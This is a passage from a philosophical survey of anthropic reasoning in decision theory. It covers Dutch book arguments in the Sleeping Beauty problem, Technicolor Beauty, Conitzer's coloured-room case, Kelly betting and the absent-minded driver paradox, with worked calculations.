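For the equivalence to hold, Beauty must be certain that she bets the same way at all the wakings she cannot tell apart, and accepting a bet must give her no evidence about the coin and have no consequences apart from the payout. Suppose an evidential halfer instead thinks that accepting now raises the probability of accepting at the other waking only from 1/4 to 3/4. She then counts the loss on Tails one and a half times instead of twice, and accepts some bets on Heads that she would have rejected as a policy on Sunday. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, adds that the proof requires her to have the same information at every waking, and that the equivalence can fail when she does not.

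Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that this does not conflict with Teller's result. The two may seem to conflict because a halfer who keeps her credence at 1/2 because she thinks she has learned nothing relevant seems to be conditioning in the ordinary way. Milano holds that a standard Bayesian framework can represent the problem, that the thirder's answer satisfies the framework's principles, and that the Dutch books against halfers do not undermine the usual arguments for conditioning.

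### Losing money without being irrational

One can also accept that a causal halfer loses money and deny that this makes her irrational. Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, took this position. In his version, the waking bet wins 60 on Heads and loses 40 on Tails. With a credence of 1/2 in each, Beauty's expected total depends on what she does now and what she would do at the other waking after Tails:

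| | Accepts on the other day | Refuses on the other day |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −10 | +10 |
| Refuses now | −20 | 0 |

Accepting now raises Beauty's expected total by 10, whatever she does on the other day. But if she reasons this way at every waking, she expects to lose 10, whereas she would lose nothing by always refusing. The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does. If Beauty also takes a Sunday bet that wins 75 on Tails and loses 65 on Heads, she is sure to lose 5.

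Schwarz compared Beauty with a woman who plays a game with her own clone. Each has a box, and depending on a coin toss, either both boxes contain 60 or both are empty. A player who opens her box keeps any money in it, but she must pay 40 if it is empty and another 40 if her clone opens an empty box. Her expected payoffs are the same as Beauty's. A causal decision theorist opens her box, because leaving it shut would not stop her clone from opening the other one. Schwarz argued that Beauty should likewise accept the bet, since she can only control what she does now. In his view, a Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how a person values things, and this one shows only that Beauty is in a prisoner's dilemma with herself.

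A reader objected that clones may have different interests, whereas Beauty keeps all the winnings and bears all the losses. Schwarz correctly replied that the payoffs already allow for this. But the cases also differ because each clone has one box to open whichever way the coin lands, so thirders and halfers have the same credences in that game and face the same dilemma. In Sleeping Beauty, a causal thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 40, or about −6.67, so she refuses it, as she planned on Sunday. A thirder can therefore attribute the dilemma in Sleeping Beauty to the halfer's credence.

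### Do bets reveal credences?

We can infer what someone believes from her bets only if we know how she gets from beliefs to bets. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both want odds of at least two to one before they will bet on Heads, so a bookmaker could not tell them apart by watching them bet.

The odds they accept also depend on which bets the bookmaker honours. Suppose he takes a bet at every waking but honours only the one from Monday. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer are then both willing to bet on Heads at even odds, though neither has changed her credence in Heads. The thirder is willing because she thinks Monday-and-Heads and Monday-and-Tails equally likely, and the halfer because she now counts only one loss after Tails.

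The causal halfer also does badly under this arrangement. Her credence is 1/2 in Monday-and-Heads and only 1/4 in Monday-and-Tails, so she would accept a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails. Combined with Hitchcock's Sunday bet, this guarantees a loss of 5. The same payoffs gave the Lewisian halfer a sure loss after she learned the day, but here they also give a double halfer a sure loss, because she bets without knowing that it is Monday.

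Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agree with Hitchcock that Beauty should bet as if her credence in Heads were 1/3, but deny that her credence should therefore be 1/3. In one of their examples, if a fair coin lands Heads, someone secretly replaces your money and the bookmaker's with perfect forgeries. If it lands Tails, the money is real. The bookmaker then offers you an even bet on Heads. You should refuse, since you can only win fake money or lose real money, but you have no reason to think Heads less likely than Tails.

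Their other example is closer to Sleeping Beauty. After Tails, the bookmaker twice offers you a real bet on Heads at even odds. After Heads, he makes only one real offer and you hallucinate another, either before it or after it. When you seem to get an offer, it could be either of the two real ones after Tails, the real one after Heads or the hallucination. Each has a probability of 1/4, so with a stake of $s$, accepting is worth

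$$\tfrac14(-s)+\tfrac14(-s)+\tfrac14(s)+\tfrac14(0)=-\tfrac{s}{4}$$

You should refuse the bet even though your credence in Heads is 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb then replace the hallucination with unconsciousness and add amnesia, which turns the case into Sleeping Beauty. In both cases you are offered more real bets when you are going to lose, and you cannot tell this from the offer.

Draper and Pust found this criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing. Schwarz also rejected it, because he thought a causal halfer should bet in line with her credence. The difficulty is the move from hallucination to unconsciousness. A person who may be hallucinating can't rule out any of the four possibilities, but Beauty can rule out Tuesday-and-Heads once she is awake. A thirder will say that this is why her credence in Heads should fall to 1/3, as in Ackermans's argument about the dreaming Beauty.

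A halfer will say that her credence in Heads stays at 1/2 and now belongs entirely to Monday-and-Heads. But then accepting an even bet is worth $\tfrac12 s-\tfrac14 s-\tfrac14 s=0$, not the negative value that Bradley and Leitgeb found. To have a reason to refuse the bet, she still has to count both losses after Tails, as evidential theory requires. Bradley and Leitgeb's examples show that a person's odds can differ from her credence, but they don't give a causal halfer a reason to refuse Hitchcock's bet.

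### Sleeping Kelly

All of these arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects to this assumption. He supposes that she can stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds on Sunday and at each waking, and that the experiment is repeated many times, with her wealth carried over between runs. To maximise her expected wealth, she should stake everything on Tails every time. After one run she would have either nothing or eight times her starting wealth, an average of four times. But the coin will eventually land Heads, and she will lose everything.

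Abramowitz therefore looks for the stakes that make her wealth grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction $f$ on Tails on Sunday and $g$ on Tails at each waking, then one run with Heads and one with Tails multiply her wealth by

$$(1-f)(1+f)(1-g)(1+g)^2$$

This is largest when $f=0$ and $g=1/3$, which gives growth of about 9% per run. The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing repeated bets. At even odds, a gambler who follows it and has a probability $p$ of winning stakes a fraction $2p-1$ of her wealth. A stake of 1/3 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for Tails, and Abramowitz concludes that "Sleeping Kelly", a Beauty who bets by this rule, is a thirder.

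He also finds that a halfer can still be exploited even if she accepts only bets that she expects to grow her wealth in the long run. Suppose, using figures close to his, that the waking bet adds 50% to her wealth on Heads and takes away 33% on Tails. A halfer accepts it because 1.5 × 0.67 is slightly more than one. On Sunday she also accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on Tails and takes away 34% on Heads. The two bets leave her with 99% of her wealth after Heads and about 90% after Tails, when she takes the waking bet twice.

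A thirder gives the Tails factor twice the weight of the Heads factor. She refuses the waking bet because 1.5 × 0.67² is about 0.67, which is below one. Abramowitz proves that no such pair of bets can exploit her. If she finds both bets acceptable, the product of her overall growth factors after Heads and after Tails is more than one, so they cannot both be below one.

Abramowitz thinks a rational Beauty would also refuse Hitchcock's original bets, because a long series of fixed stakes at even odds eventually ruins anyone with limited wealth. But this objection matters little when the stakes are small compared with her wealth. If she has 10,000 dollars, the bets pass Abramowitz's growth test once each pays a few extra cents, and a causal halfer who accepts them still loses nearly 5 dollars.

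Abramowitz's result depends on repeating the experiment many times and on stakes that are fractions of Beauty's wealth. It also assumes that a halfer evaluates each waking bet as if she will make it only once. An evidential halfer would expect to make the bet twice after Tails, so she would square the factor by which each bet multiplies her wealth in that case. She would then refuse the losing bet that the other halfer accepts, and would stake 1/3 of her wealth when free to choose. The growth formula gives Heads and Tails equal weight and contains no credence on waking. Abramowitz gets the figure of 2/3 only by working back from the stake with a formula for a bet made only once.

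## Awakenings in rooms of different colours

Briggs's match between causal thirders and evidential halfers holds only if Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. Two real wakings would differ at least slightly, such as in the light through the window. These differences can change a halfer's credences, even though they seem unrelated to the coin, and can make an evidential decision theorist lose money whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

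### Technicolor Beauty

In Technicolor Beauty, Titelbaum (2008) used coloured paper to let Beauty tell her wakings apart. While the researchers toss the coin, her friend rolls a die to decide whether to leave out red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse.

| Coin and die | Prior | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, odd | 1/4 | red | asleep |
| Heads, even | 1/4 | blue | asleep |
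| Tails, odd | 1/4 | red | blue |
| Tails, even | 1/4 | blue | red |

Suppose Beauty wakes and sees red. She can rule out only the world with Heads and an even roll. The Halfer Rule rescales the other three worlds to 1/3 each, so her credence in Heads is 1/3. It would also be 1/3 if she saw blue. A thirder gets the same figure, because each of the three worlds contains one red waking. The standard halfer therefore moves from 1/2 to 1/3 after seeing a sheet of paper whose colour depends only on a die roll.

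Titelbaum used the case to argue for 1/3 in the original problem. To answer the objection that the coloured paper changes the problem, he considered the moment after Beauty wakes but before she sees the paper. She is then in the same position as the original Beauty, except that she knows about her friend's plan, which has no bearing on the coin. She is also certain that she is about to see red or blue and not both. If her credence in Heads should be 1/3 supposing that she sees red, and 1/3 supposing that she sees blue, it should already be 1/3 before she sees either.

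Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, rejects the last step. After Tails, Beauty sees both colours, so "red" and "blue" overlap. Each has probability 3/4, and working back from either one gives 1/2 for Heads. This is correct if "red" means that she sees red at some point in the experiment. But Titelbaum's argument is about the sheet she is about to see, which can't be both colours. Zhang's halfer also has to accept that her credence will drop from 1/2 to 1/3 when she looks, whichever colour she sees.

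Dorr, in *A challenge for halfers*, objects to this kind of foreseeable drop. He gives Beauty's room a skylight that shows her which of $n$ equally likely kinds of weather it is. Each day's weather is independent of the other day's and of the coin. If she conditions on the fact that she wakes at least once in the weather she sees, her credence in Heads is $n/(3n-1)$, which is the earlier formula for the fly on the lamp with $p=1/n$. With two kinds of weather it is 2/5, and with many it is nearly 1/3. Any real waking also comes with details such as shadows on the ceiling, traffic noise and hunger, so the halfer's answer would be close to 1/3 in every realistic version of the problem. It would be 1/2 only if Beauty were certain that her two wakings would be exactly alike.

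Dorr then supposes that Beauty has to keep her eyes shut for a moment after waking. During that moment, a halfer of this kind has a credence of 1/2 in Heads, although she knows that she will have good reason to lower it as soon as she opens her eyes. Dorr finds this absurd, because Beauty doesn't need to look if the result will be the same whatever she sees.

### A halfer who stays at 1/2

John Pittard replied that halfers can keep 1/2 in Technicolor Beauty by reading their own position differently. Conitzer gives one reading that has this result. Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings she has in the actual world. After Heads and an odd roll, her only waking is red, so the draw is certain to be red. After Tails, one of her two wakings is red, so the probability is 1/2. By Bayes' theorem,

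$$P(\text{Heads}\mid\text{red})=\frac{1\cdot\frac14}{1\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot\frac14}=\frac12$$

This reading also avoids Conitzer's counterexample to the Halfer Rule. In it, researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. They show her how the first coin landed on Monday and how the second landed on Tuesday, but she can't tell the coins apart. Suppose she sees Heads. Her confidence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, since the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. But she can rule out only the world with two Tails, and the Halfer Rule gives 1/3 to each of the other three. The coins match in only one of those, so the rule sets her confidence at 1/3.

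If she sees Tails, her credence that they match is again 1/3. So she knows on Sunday, when her credence is 1/2, that it will be 1/3 at both wakings. If the researchers tell her a few minutes later what day it is, her credence returns to 1/2, whichever day they name. She can foresee this change too, and nobody interferes with her memory between the two credences. Thirding gives 1/2 throughout, because the world with two Heads contains two wakings at which she sees Heads. The random-draw reading also gives 1/2.

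However, the random-draw reading has problems of its own. Suppose the researchers let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails. When she sees Heads, her credence that the coins match is now 1/3. Her credence therefore depends on whether the researchers would have woken her to see Tails, even though she knows she is not seeing Tails.

Pittard showed that his version of halfing can lead two people with the same information to disagree. For example, a visitor could come on a randomly chosen day of the original two-day Sleeping Beauty experiment, with neither her nor Beauty knowing which day it is. If the visitor finds Beauty awake, the visitor's credence in Heads should be 1/3, because she was certain to find Beauty awake after Tails but had only an even chance of doing so after Heads. Beauty reasons that a random one of her wakings has an even chance of including the visitor whichever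 way the coin landed, so her credence stays at 1/2. Neither has any information to share that the other lacks. Pittard argues that people in this position may reasonably keep different beliefs. Conitzer points out that someone could make money from the two of them by betting with each at her own odds.

### White, black and grey

Halfers can avoid the losing bet in Hitchcock's Dutch book by adopting evidential decision theory. Zhang recommends this, partly because a Beauty choosing on Monday has not yet made Tuesday's choice and so has little reason to treat it as fixed. But Conitzer devised a Dutch book against evidential decision theorists that works even when halfers and thirders agree about the credences.

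Researchers wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, with the usual drug in between, and toss two fair coins to choose the colours of her rooms. One coin has a white side and a black side, and determines the colour of Monday's room. The other has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black if Monday's was white, and white if Monday's was black. The four possible colour sequences are equally likely.

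Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. She can rule out black followed by grey. Each of the other three sequences contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each of them 1/3. The random-draw reading gives the same credences, because she wakes twice in every sequence. Her credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3, and by symmetry it is also 2/3 in a black room.

A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet. The Sunday bet costs 20 and pays 42 if the coin lands Grey. The waking bet costs 24 and pays 33 if the coin lands Opposite, and he offers it whenever she wakes in a white or black room, but never in a grey one.

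| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Waking bets | −24 | +9 +9 | +9 +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of +1, so she accepts it on either decision theory. A causal decision theorist then refuses the waking bet because she expects it to pay 2/3 × 33, or 22, which is less than the 24 it costs.

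An evidential decision theorist in a white room takes her choice as a sign of what she does in a black one. The two situations are mirror images, with the same bet and the same odds, so if she accepts now she expects to accept there too. If the coin landed Opposite, she therefore expects to win 9 twice:

$$\tfrac23\times 18-\tfrac13\times 24=+4$$

She accepts the waking bet in white rooms and in black ones, and loses 2 in every sequence. On Sunday she could have worked out that always accepting it was a bad policy:

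$$\tfrac12\times 18-\tfrac12\times 24=-3$$

The difference arises because her calculation in the white room uses a biased selection of worlds. Always accepting the waking bet earns −24, +18, +18 and −24 in the four sequences, an average of −3. When she sees white, she drops the sequence of black followed by grey, and the average of the other three is +4. Dropping that sequence biases her calculation because she is also counting what she does in black rooms, and this is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. Dropping it would be harmless if she were evaluating only her choice in white rooms, since it contains none. When she wakes in a black room, she drops the other losing sequence in the same way. Both winning sequences contain both colours, so she counts them whichever colour she sees, and the policy can look good in both rooms despite losing money on average.

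Conitzer suggests how a causal thirder might explain the failure. On this account, an evidential theorist wrongly counts the effects of her act again at every decision point like her own, and a halfer wrongly gives no extra credence to worlds with many points that she cannot distinguish from her own. In Sleeping Beauty, the same points meet both descriptions, so the two mistakes cancel and an evidential halfer bets well. When the rooms are white and black, the decisions are still alike but she can easily tell them apart, so nothing cancels the evidential mistake. An updateless agent would avoid the loss by judging the policy as she did on Sunday.

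### Is a choice in white evidence about a choice in black?

An evidential theorist could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Her expected choices in black rooms then add the same amount to the value of both options, so she refuses the waking bet for the same reason a causal theorist does.

Conitzer finds this hard to believe. If we see Kim be kind to a person on her left, we also become more confident that she is kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as deafness in one ear. He grants that details could be added to Beauty's story to make the colours matter. For example, a brain scan might have shown that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms. But the scan might equally have shown that colour has no influence on her decisions, and evidential theory has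 a problem if the Dutch book works in even one such version of the story.

The link between the two choices doesn't have to be perfect, either. Suppose that accepting in a white room raises her probability of accepting in a black one by $q$. The advantage of accepting is then

$$\tfrac23(9+9q)-\tfrac13\times 24=6q-2$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is more than 1/3. Someone who knows that she usually treats similar bets alike will easily pass that threshold.

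Another possible reply, that the bookmaker is cheating, fails because he needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can see for herself. Hitchcock showed that a bookmaker who knew it was Monday could exploit a thirder unfairly, but this one could go through the whole experiment beside Beauty, taking the same drug. He could even explain his scheme to her on Sunday, and she would still accept the bets.

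She might also blame the drug, and say that a forgetful person's losses aren't evidence of irrationality. Conitzer answers with a version in which nobody forgets anything. Two women share a bank account and want to maximize its balance. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever Beauty would have woken in a black one. They cannot communicate, but they think so much alike that each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's. A woman who wakes assigns a probability of 2/3 to the other also being awake, so she does the same calculation, gets +4 and accepts, and together they lose 2.

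Conitzer admits that a sure loss shared by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality, since rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also reach an outcome that both dislike. But unlike those players, these two women want exactly the same thing. He thinks the argument is a serious problem for evidential theory, though it doesn't apply to cases in which a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, such as a brain lesion or a prediction. An evidential theorist could try to restrict her theory to those cases, but Conitzer is unsure whether anyone could do so coherently.

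### When winnings simply add up

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) also proved that a thirder who follows causal decision theory maximises her expected winnings, as judged on Sunday, in every decision problem that he calls additive, whereas a causal halfer sometimes does not. In an additive problem, Beauty's choices do not affect how often she wakes or what she sees when she does, and each choice adds an amount to her winnings that does not depend on her other choices. Ordinary bets, including all of those in the white, black and grey case, meet these conditions.

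The proof compares what Beauty maximises on Sunday with what she maximises when she wakes. Let $I$ be the set of wakings that fit what she now sees, $w(v)$ the world that contains waking $v$, and $\pi_v(a)$ the amount that act $a$ earns there. On Sunday, the expected contribution of doing $a$ at all of these wakings is the expression on the left. A causal thirder who has just woken maximises the expression on the right:

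$$\sum_{v\in I}P(w(v))\,\pi_v(a)\qquad\qquad \sum_{v\in I}\frac{P(w(v))}{\sum_u P(u)\,n(u)}\;\pi_v(a)$$

The two expressions differ only by a denominator that her choice cannot change, so the same act is best under both. Since the problem is additive, choosing the best act for each set of wakings also gives the best overall plan. A halfer divides each world's credence among the wakings in it that look the same to her, so she gives too little weight to each waking in a world with many such wakings.

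Suppose that each time the original Beauty wakes, pressing Left earns 3 if the coin landed Heads and pressing Right earns 2 if it landed Tails. A causal halfer expects 3/2 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. On Sunday, the expected value of always pressing Left is 3/2 and that of always pressing Right is 2, because she would collect twice after Tails. A causal thirder expects 1 from Left and 4/3 from Right on each waking, so she presses Right.

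Unlike Briggs's proof, this one allows Beauty to see different things at different wakings, so it covers coloured rooms. It also implies that no set of additive bets can guarantee a causal thirder a loss, provided she knows the betting scheme in advance and gets the same offer at wakings she can't tell apart. Accepting such a set would not maximise her expected winnings, since she could refuse every bet and lose nothing.

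Conitzer doubts that this settles what Beauty should believe. He shows that when payoffs are not additive, a causal agent with obviously wrong credences can earn more than one with the right ones, so high winnings do not always indicate correct beliefs. He thinks additive problems are a natural class to use, but he cannot rule out that another natural class would favour halfers. A determined halfer can also deny that her Sunday expectations matter once she is awake. She maximises her expected winnings according to her current credences, and she may accept the mismatch with Sunday rather than give up her other reasons for 1/2.

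To remove that last doubt, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. In an additive problem, her choices should therefore follow directly from her beliefs about the present waking. In the Left and Right game, such a Beauty will press Left if she is a halfer and Right if she is a thirder, and either choice is correct by her own credence. The argument against the halfer was that she earned less in total over the experiment, but it doesn't apply here because this Beauty doesn't care about the total.

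## The absent-minded driver

A coin toss determines how often Beauty wakes, whatever she does. In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, the number of decision points the driver reaches depends on his own choices, so his beliefs about where he is depend on what he believes he does at those points.

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. He has to take the second motorway exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The two junctions look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this when he makes his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein called this kind of forgetting absent-mindedness, meaning that a single journey can take the agent through two decision points that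 he can't tell apart.

### A driver without a coin

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He can plan either to leave at every junction or to drive on at every junction. Leaving earns 0 because he takes the first exit, and driving on earns 1, so he plans to drive on.

Then he reaches a junction. Someone who always drives on passes both junctions, so he gives a credence of 1/2 to being at each. Leaving now is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and driving on is worth 1, so he wants to leave. But if this reasoning makes him leave, it would have made him leave at the first junction too. He must therefore be at the first junction now, and he should drive on, because leaving there is worth 0.

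People often have good reason to drop a plan, because their tastes change or they learn something. But the driver's tastes are the same as they were in the bar, and he always knew that he would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict here between two principles: that he should keep to the best plan unless his information or preferences change, and that he should maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs, whenever he has to choose.

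### A coin at each junction

He does better if he can toss a biased coin at each junction. Let $p$ be the probability that he drives on. He reaches the motel with probability $p^2$ and home with probability $p(1-p)$, so the plan is worth

$$U(p)=1\cdot p^2+4\cdot p(1-p)=4p-3p^2$$

The slope of this curve is $4-6p$, which is zero at $p=2/3$. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Even deciding by a fair coin would give him 5/4.

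The driver has to toss the coin afresh at each junction. If he tossed it once in the bar to decide between always leaving and always driving on, his expected payoff would only be an average of 0 and 1. Fresh tosses can come out differently at the two junctions, and he gets home only if they do. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with showing in 1957 that only absent-minded agents can gain from randomising at their decision points. Any other agent faces a given choice at most once per journey, so the expected payoff is linear in the probability of each act, and some single act is at least as good as any mixture. The driver can face his choice twice, so his expected payoff includes a $p^2$ term.

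The coin doesn't remove the conflict, however. Suppose the driver reaches a junction with the 2/3 plan in mind. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so thirding gives the first a credence of

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac23}=\frac35$$

If he now reconsiders the whole plan with this credence fixed, and assumes that any new probability $p$ would apply at this junction and any later one, he values it at

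$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\bigl(p+4(1-p)\bigr)$$

This is largest at $p=1/3$, where it equals 9/5. The original plan scores only 8/5, so he wants to change it. But changing it would also change his credence about which junction he is at. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when he evaluates it at the bar. He would be content with the original plan, which was the best one at the bar, only if he were certain that he was at the first junction, and Piccione and Rubinstein thought that belief unreasonable.

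### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that the considerations at the junction differ from those in the bar, but that there is no inconsistency. At a junction, the driver decides only what he does there, although he knows he would reason the same way at the other junction. He can coordinate the two choices only in the bar.

On this view he should ask which act is better now, assuming that he follows the 2/3 plan at the other junction. If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second:

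$$\tfrac35\times 0+\tfrac25\times 4=\tfrac85$$

If he drives on from the first junction, he will reach the second and toss his coin, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1:

$$\tfrac35\times 2+\tfrac25\times 1=\tfrac85$$

The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan has this property. If he expected to drive on with a probability above 2/3, he would think it fairly likely that he had already passed the first exit, and leaving would look better. If the probability were below 2/3, driving on would look better.

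This is the causal test applied with thirding credences. Piccione and Rubinstein had described it themselves as the "modified multiself" approach, thanking Aumann and Myerson, but they didn't think it was the only reasonable way to reason at a junction. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they objected that Aumann and his co-authors had dismissed control over a later junction as a kind of wizardry. They found it just as mysterious that a driver should think his present choice has no bearing on what he will do in identical circumstances at a later junction.

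Other replies reached the same 2/3 plan by different routes. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that theorists should never put two decision points from one path into the same information set. He replaced the driver with two agents, either of whom might have to act first. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike has each driving on with probability 2/3. But in another equilibrium, one always leaves and the other always drives on. This equilibrium is worth 2, since they get home whenever the one who drives on goes first. No plan available to the original driver is worth that much, and Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a sign that Gilboa had changed the problem. Halpern proposed that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume that he is at the first junction. Piccione and Rubinstein could see why a driver who wants to change his plan might assume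 this, since he would have acted on the wish at the first opportunity, but not why a driver who is happy with his plan should assume it too.

Aumann and his co-authors have more trouble with the pure version of the problem, in which the driver has no coin. If he expects to drive on at the other junction, leaving now is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1, so the best plan, driving on at both junctions, fails their test. They thought this version uninteresting. Piccione and Rubinstein answered that the puzzle is most acute in this version, because a theory of rational choice should apply to whatever options the agent has. The 2/3 solution depends on the coin, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, concede that the causal theory they use works badly for agents who can't randomise.

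### Why the best plan always passes

The agreement at 2/3 is an instance of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in every decision problem of this kind, an ex ante optimal policy passes the causal test with thirding credences, whether the agent has one information set, as the driver does, or several.

To see why, take any policy and suppose that the agent adds a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of doing some act $a$ at every point in an information set $I$. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that she reaches point $h$ under the old policy, and let $G_h$ be what she would gain by switching to $a$ at $h$ alone. The chance that she switches twice is of the order of $\varepsilon^2$, which is small enough to ignore, so the value of the policy changes by about

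$$\varepsilon\sum_{h\in I}P(h)\,G_h=\varepsilon N\sum_{h\in I}Cr(h)\,G_h,\qquad N=\sum_{h\in I}P(h)$$

Here $N$ is the expected number of times she reaches $I$, and $Cr(h)=P(h)/N$ is her thirding credence that she is at $h$. The last sum is therefore the gain from $a$ that a causal thirder calculates when she has to choose. If it were positive, the small change would have improved the policy as judged in advance, so the policy could not have been optimal.

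For the driver, $N$ is $1+p$. A causal thirder who expects to drive on with probability $p$ calculates that driving on is better than leaving by $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. Multiplying this difference by $N$ gives $4-6p$, the slope of the curve he drew in the bar.

The argument also shows that a policy can pass the causal test and still be far worse than another, because the test only detects whether some small change would give a first-order improvement. In the earlier button case, where the woman wins 10 dollars for two reds and 1 for two greens, always pressing green passes. So does pressing red with probability 1/11, because each button is then worth 10/11 of a dollar to her. This is her worst policy, and it passes because the slope of her expected winnings is zero at the minimum. Tewolde and colleagues proved that the policies that pass are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the planning problem,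 where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement. These points include every optimum, along with some points that are not optimal.

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the same setting, in which the world depends on an agent's policy only through exact copies of her. Cooper and colleagues start from the claim that causal decision theory combined with thirding is compatible with the best policy, and ask whether this also holds for predictors that one can model as running such copies.

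The theorem helps with a variant that Piccione and Rubinstein offered in defence of the paradox. A computer program gives the driver the 2/3 plan and prompts him at each junction to accept or refuse it. If he refuses, the program installs a new rule, such as driving on with probability 1/3, and doesn't prompt him again. Refusing at the first junction therefore also changes the rule he follows at the second. If he believes that he accepted at any earlier junction, refusing looks worth 9/5 and accepting 8/5, so he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan.

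But always accepting is no longer the best plan. If he refuses with probability $r$ whenever the program asks, his expected payoff from the bar is

$$\tfrac43+\tfrac13 r-\tfrac23 r^2$$

which is highest at $r=1/4$, where it is 11/8. The new rule stays in force between junctions, so it gives him a little of the memory he lacks. The causal test had correctly detected that he could use it.

### Can he have a reason to toss that coin?

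Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, was not satisfied with Aumann and his co-authors' answer. If the driver expects to use the 2/3 coin at the other junction, then leaving, driving on and tossing any coin are each worth 8/5 to him now. He has no reason to prefer the 2/3 coin, and he knows that he would have none at the other junction, so it is unclear how he can be confident that he would use it there. He also can't use the test to work out how much better one coin is than another, which he would need to know if he had to pay for them.

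Aumann and his co-authors can say that the driver expects to use the coin because he decided to in the bar. The test then shows that he has nothing to gain by departing from that plan. But the driver still has to choose among policies at the planning stage. If he woke at the wheel with no memory of planning, he would have to work out the best plan first and then assume that he follows it.

Schwarz also claimed, mistakenly, that the approach fails if the first exit also has a motel worth 1, because no plan then satisfies its conditions. A plan's expected value, calculated at the bar, is then $1+3p-3p^2$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. A driver with that plan has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first junction, and leaving and driving on are each worth 2, so this plan satisfies the conditions. The general theorem guarantees that some plan does so whatever the payoffs are.

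### Halfing and the whole journey

A different driver might regard his choice now as settling what he does at both junctions, as evidential theory recommends. Whether he then keeps to the plan depends on his credences. Under the 2/3 plan, the possible journeys look like this:

| Journey ends at | Payoff | Junctions reached | Probability from the bar | Credence by halfing | Credence by thirding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
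| First exit | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Home | 4 | 2 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 8/15 |

Reaching a junction rules out none of the three journeys, so a halfer keeps the probabilities he had in the bar and still expects 4/3. If he considers another value of $p$, he works out the probability of each journey under that policy and gets the same expected payoff as in the bar, $4p-3p^2$. He therefore still chooses 2/3. Schwarz concluded that the paradox arises only for thirders.

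Thirding gives more weight to journeys with two junctions, which are the ones that earn something, so the causal thirder's expected payoff rises from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at the junction, although he keeps to the same plan. Grove and Halpern thought this rise was a puzzle in its own right. In the bar, the driver would consider 4/3 fair compensation for giving up the journey, but at the first junction he would refuse it. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern observed that halfing-style weights make the two values equal.

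The change in belief occurs even when the agent has no choice to make. In Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), *The Forgetful Passenger*, a passenger is in a car that leaves the road at each of two exits with probability 1/2. Before the journey, the chance that the car takes the first exit is 1/2. When the passenger reaches a junction he can't identify, thirding gives him credence 2/3 that it is the first, and so credence 1/3 that the car takes the first exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that an absent-minded person's probabilities can shift in this way even if he has learned nothing new. A halfer doesn't have to explain a shift, because his credence that the car takes the first exit stays at 1/2.

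Evidential theory and thirding together count the second junction twice, as they did with Beauty's Tuesday. The driver then values a policy at

$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p}$$

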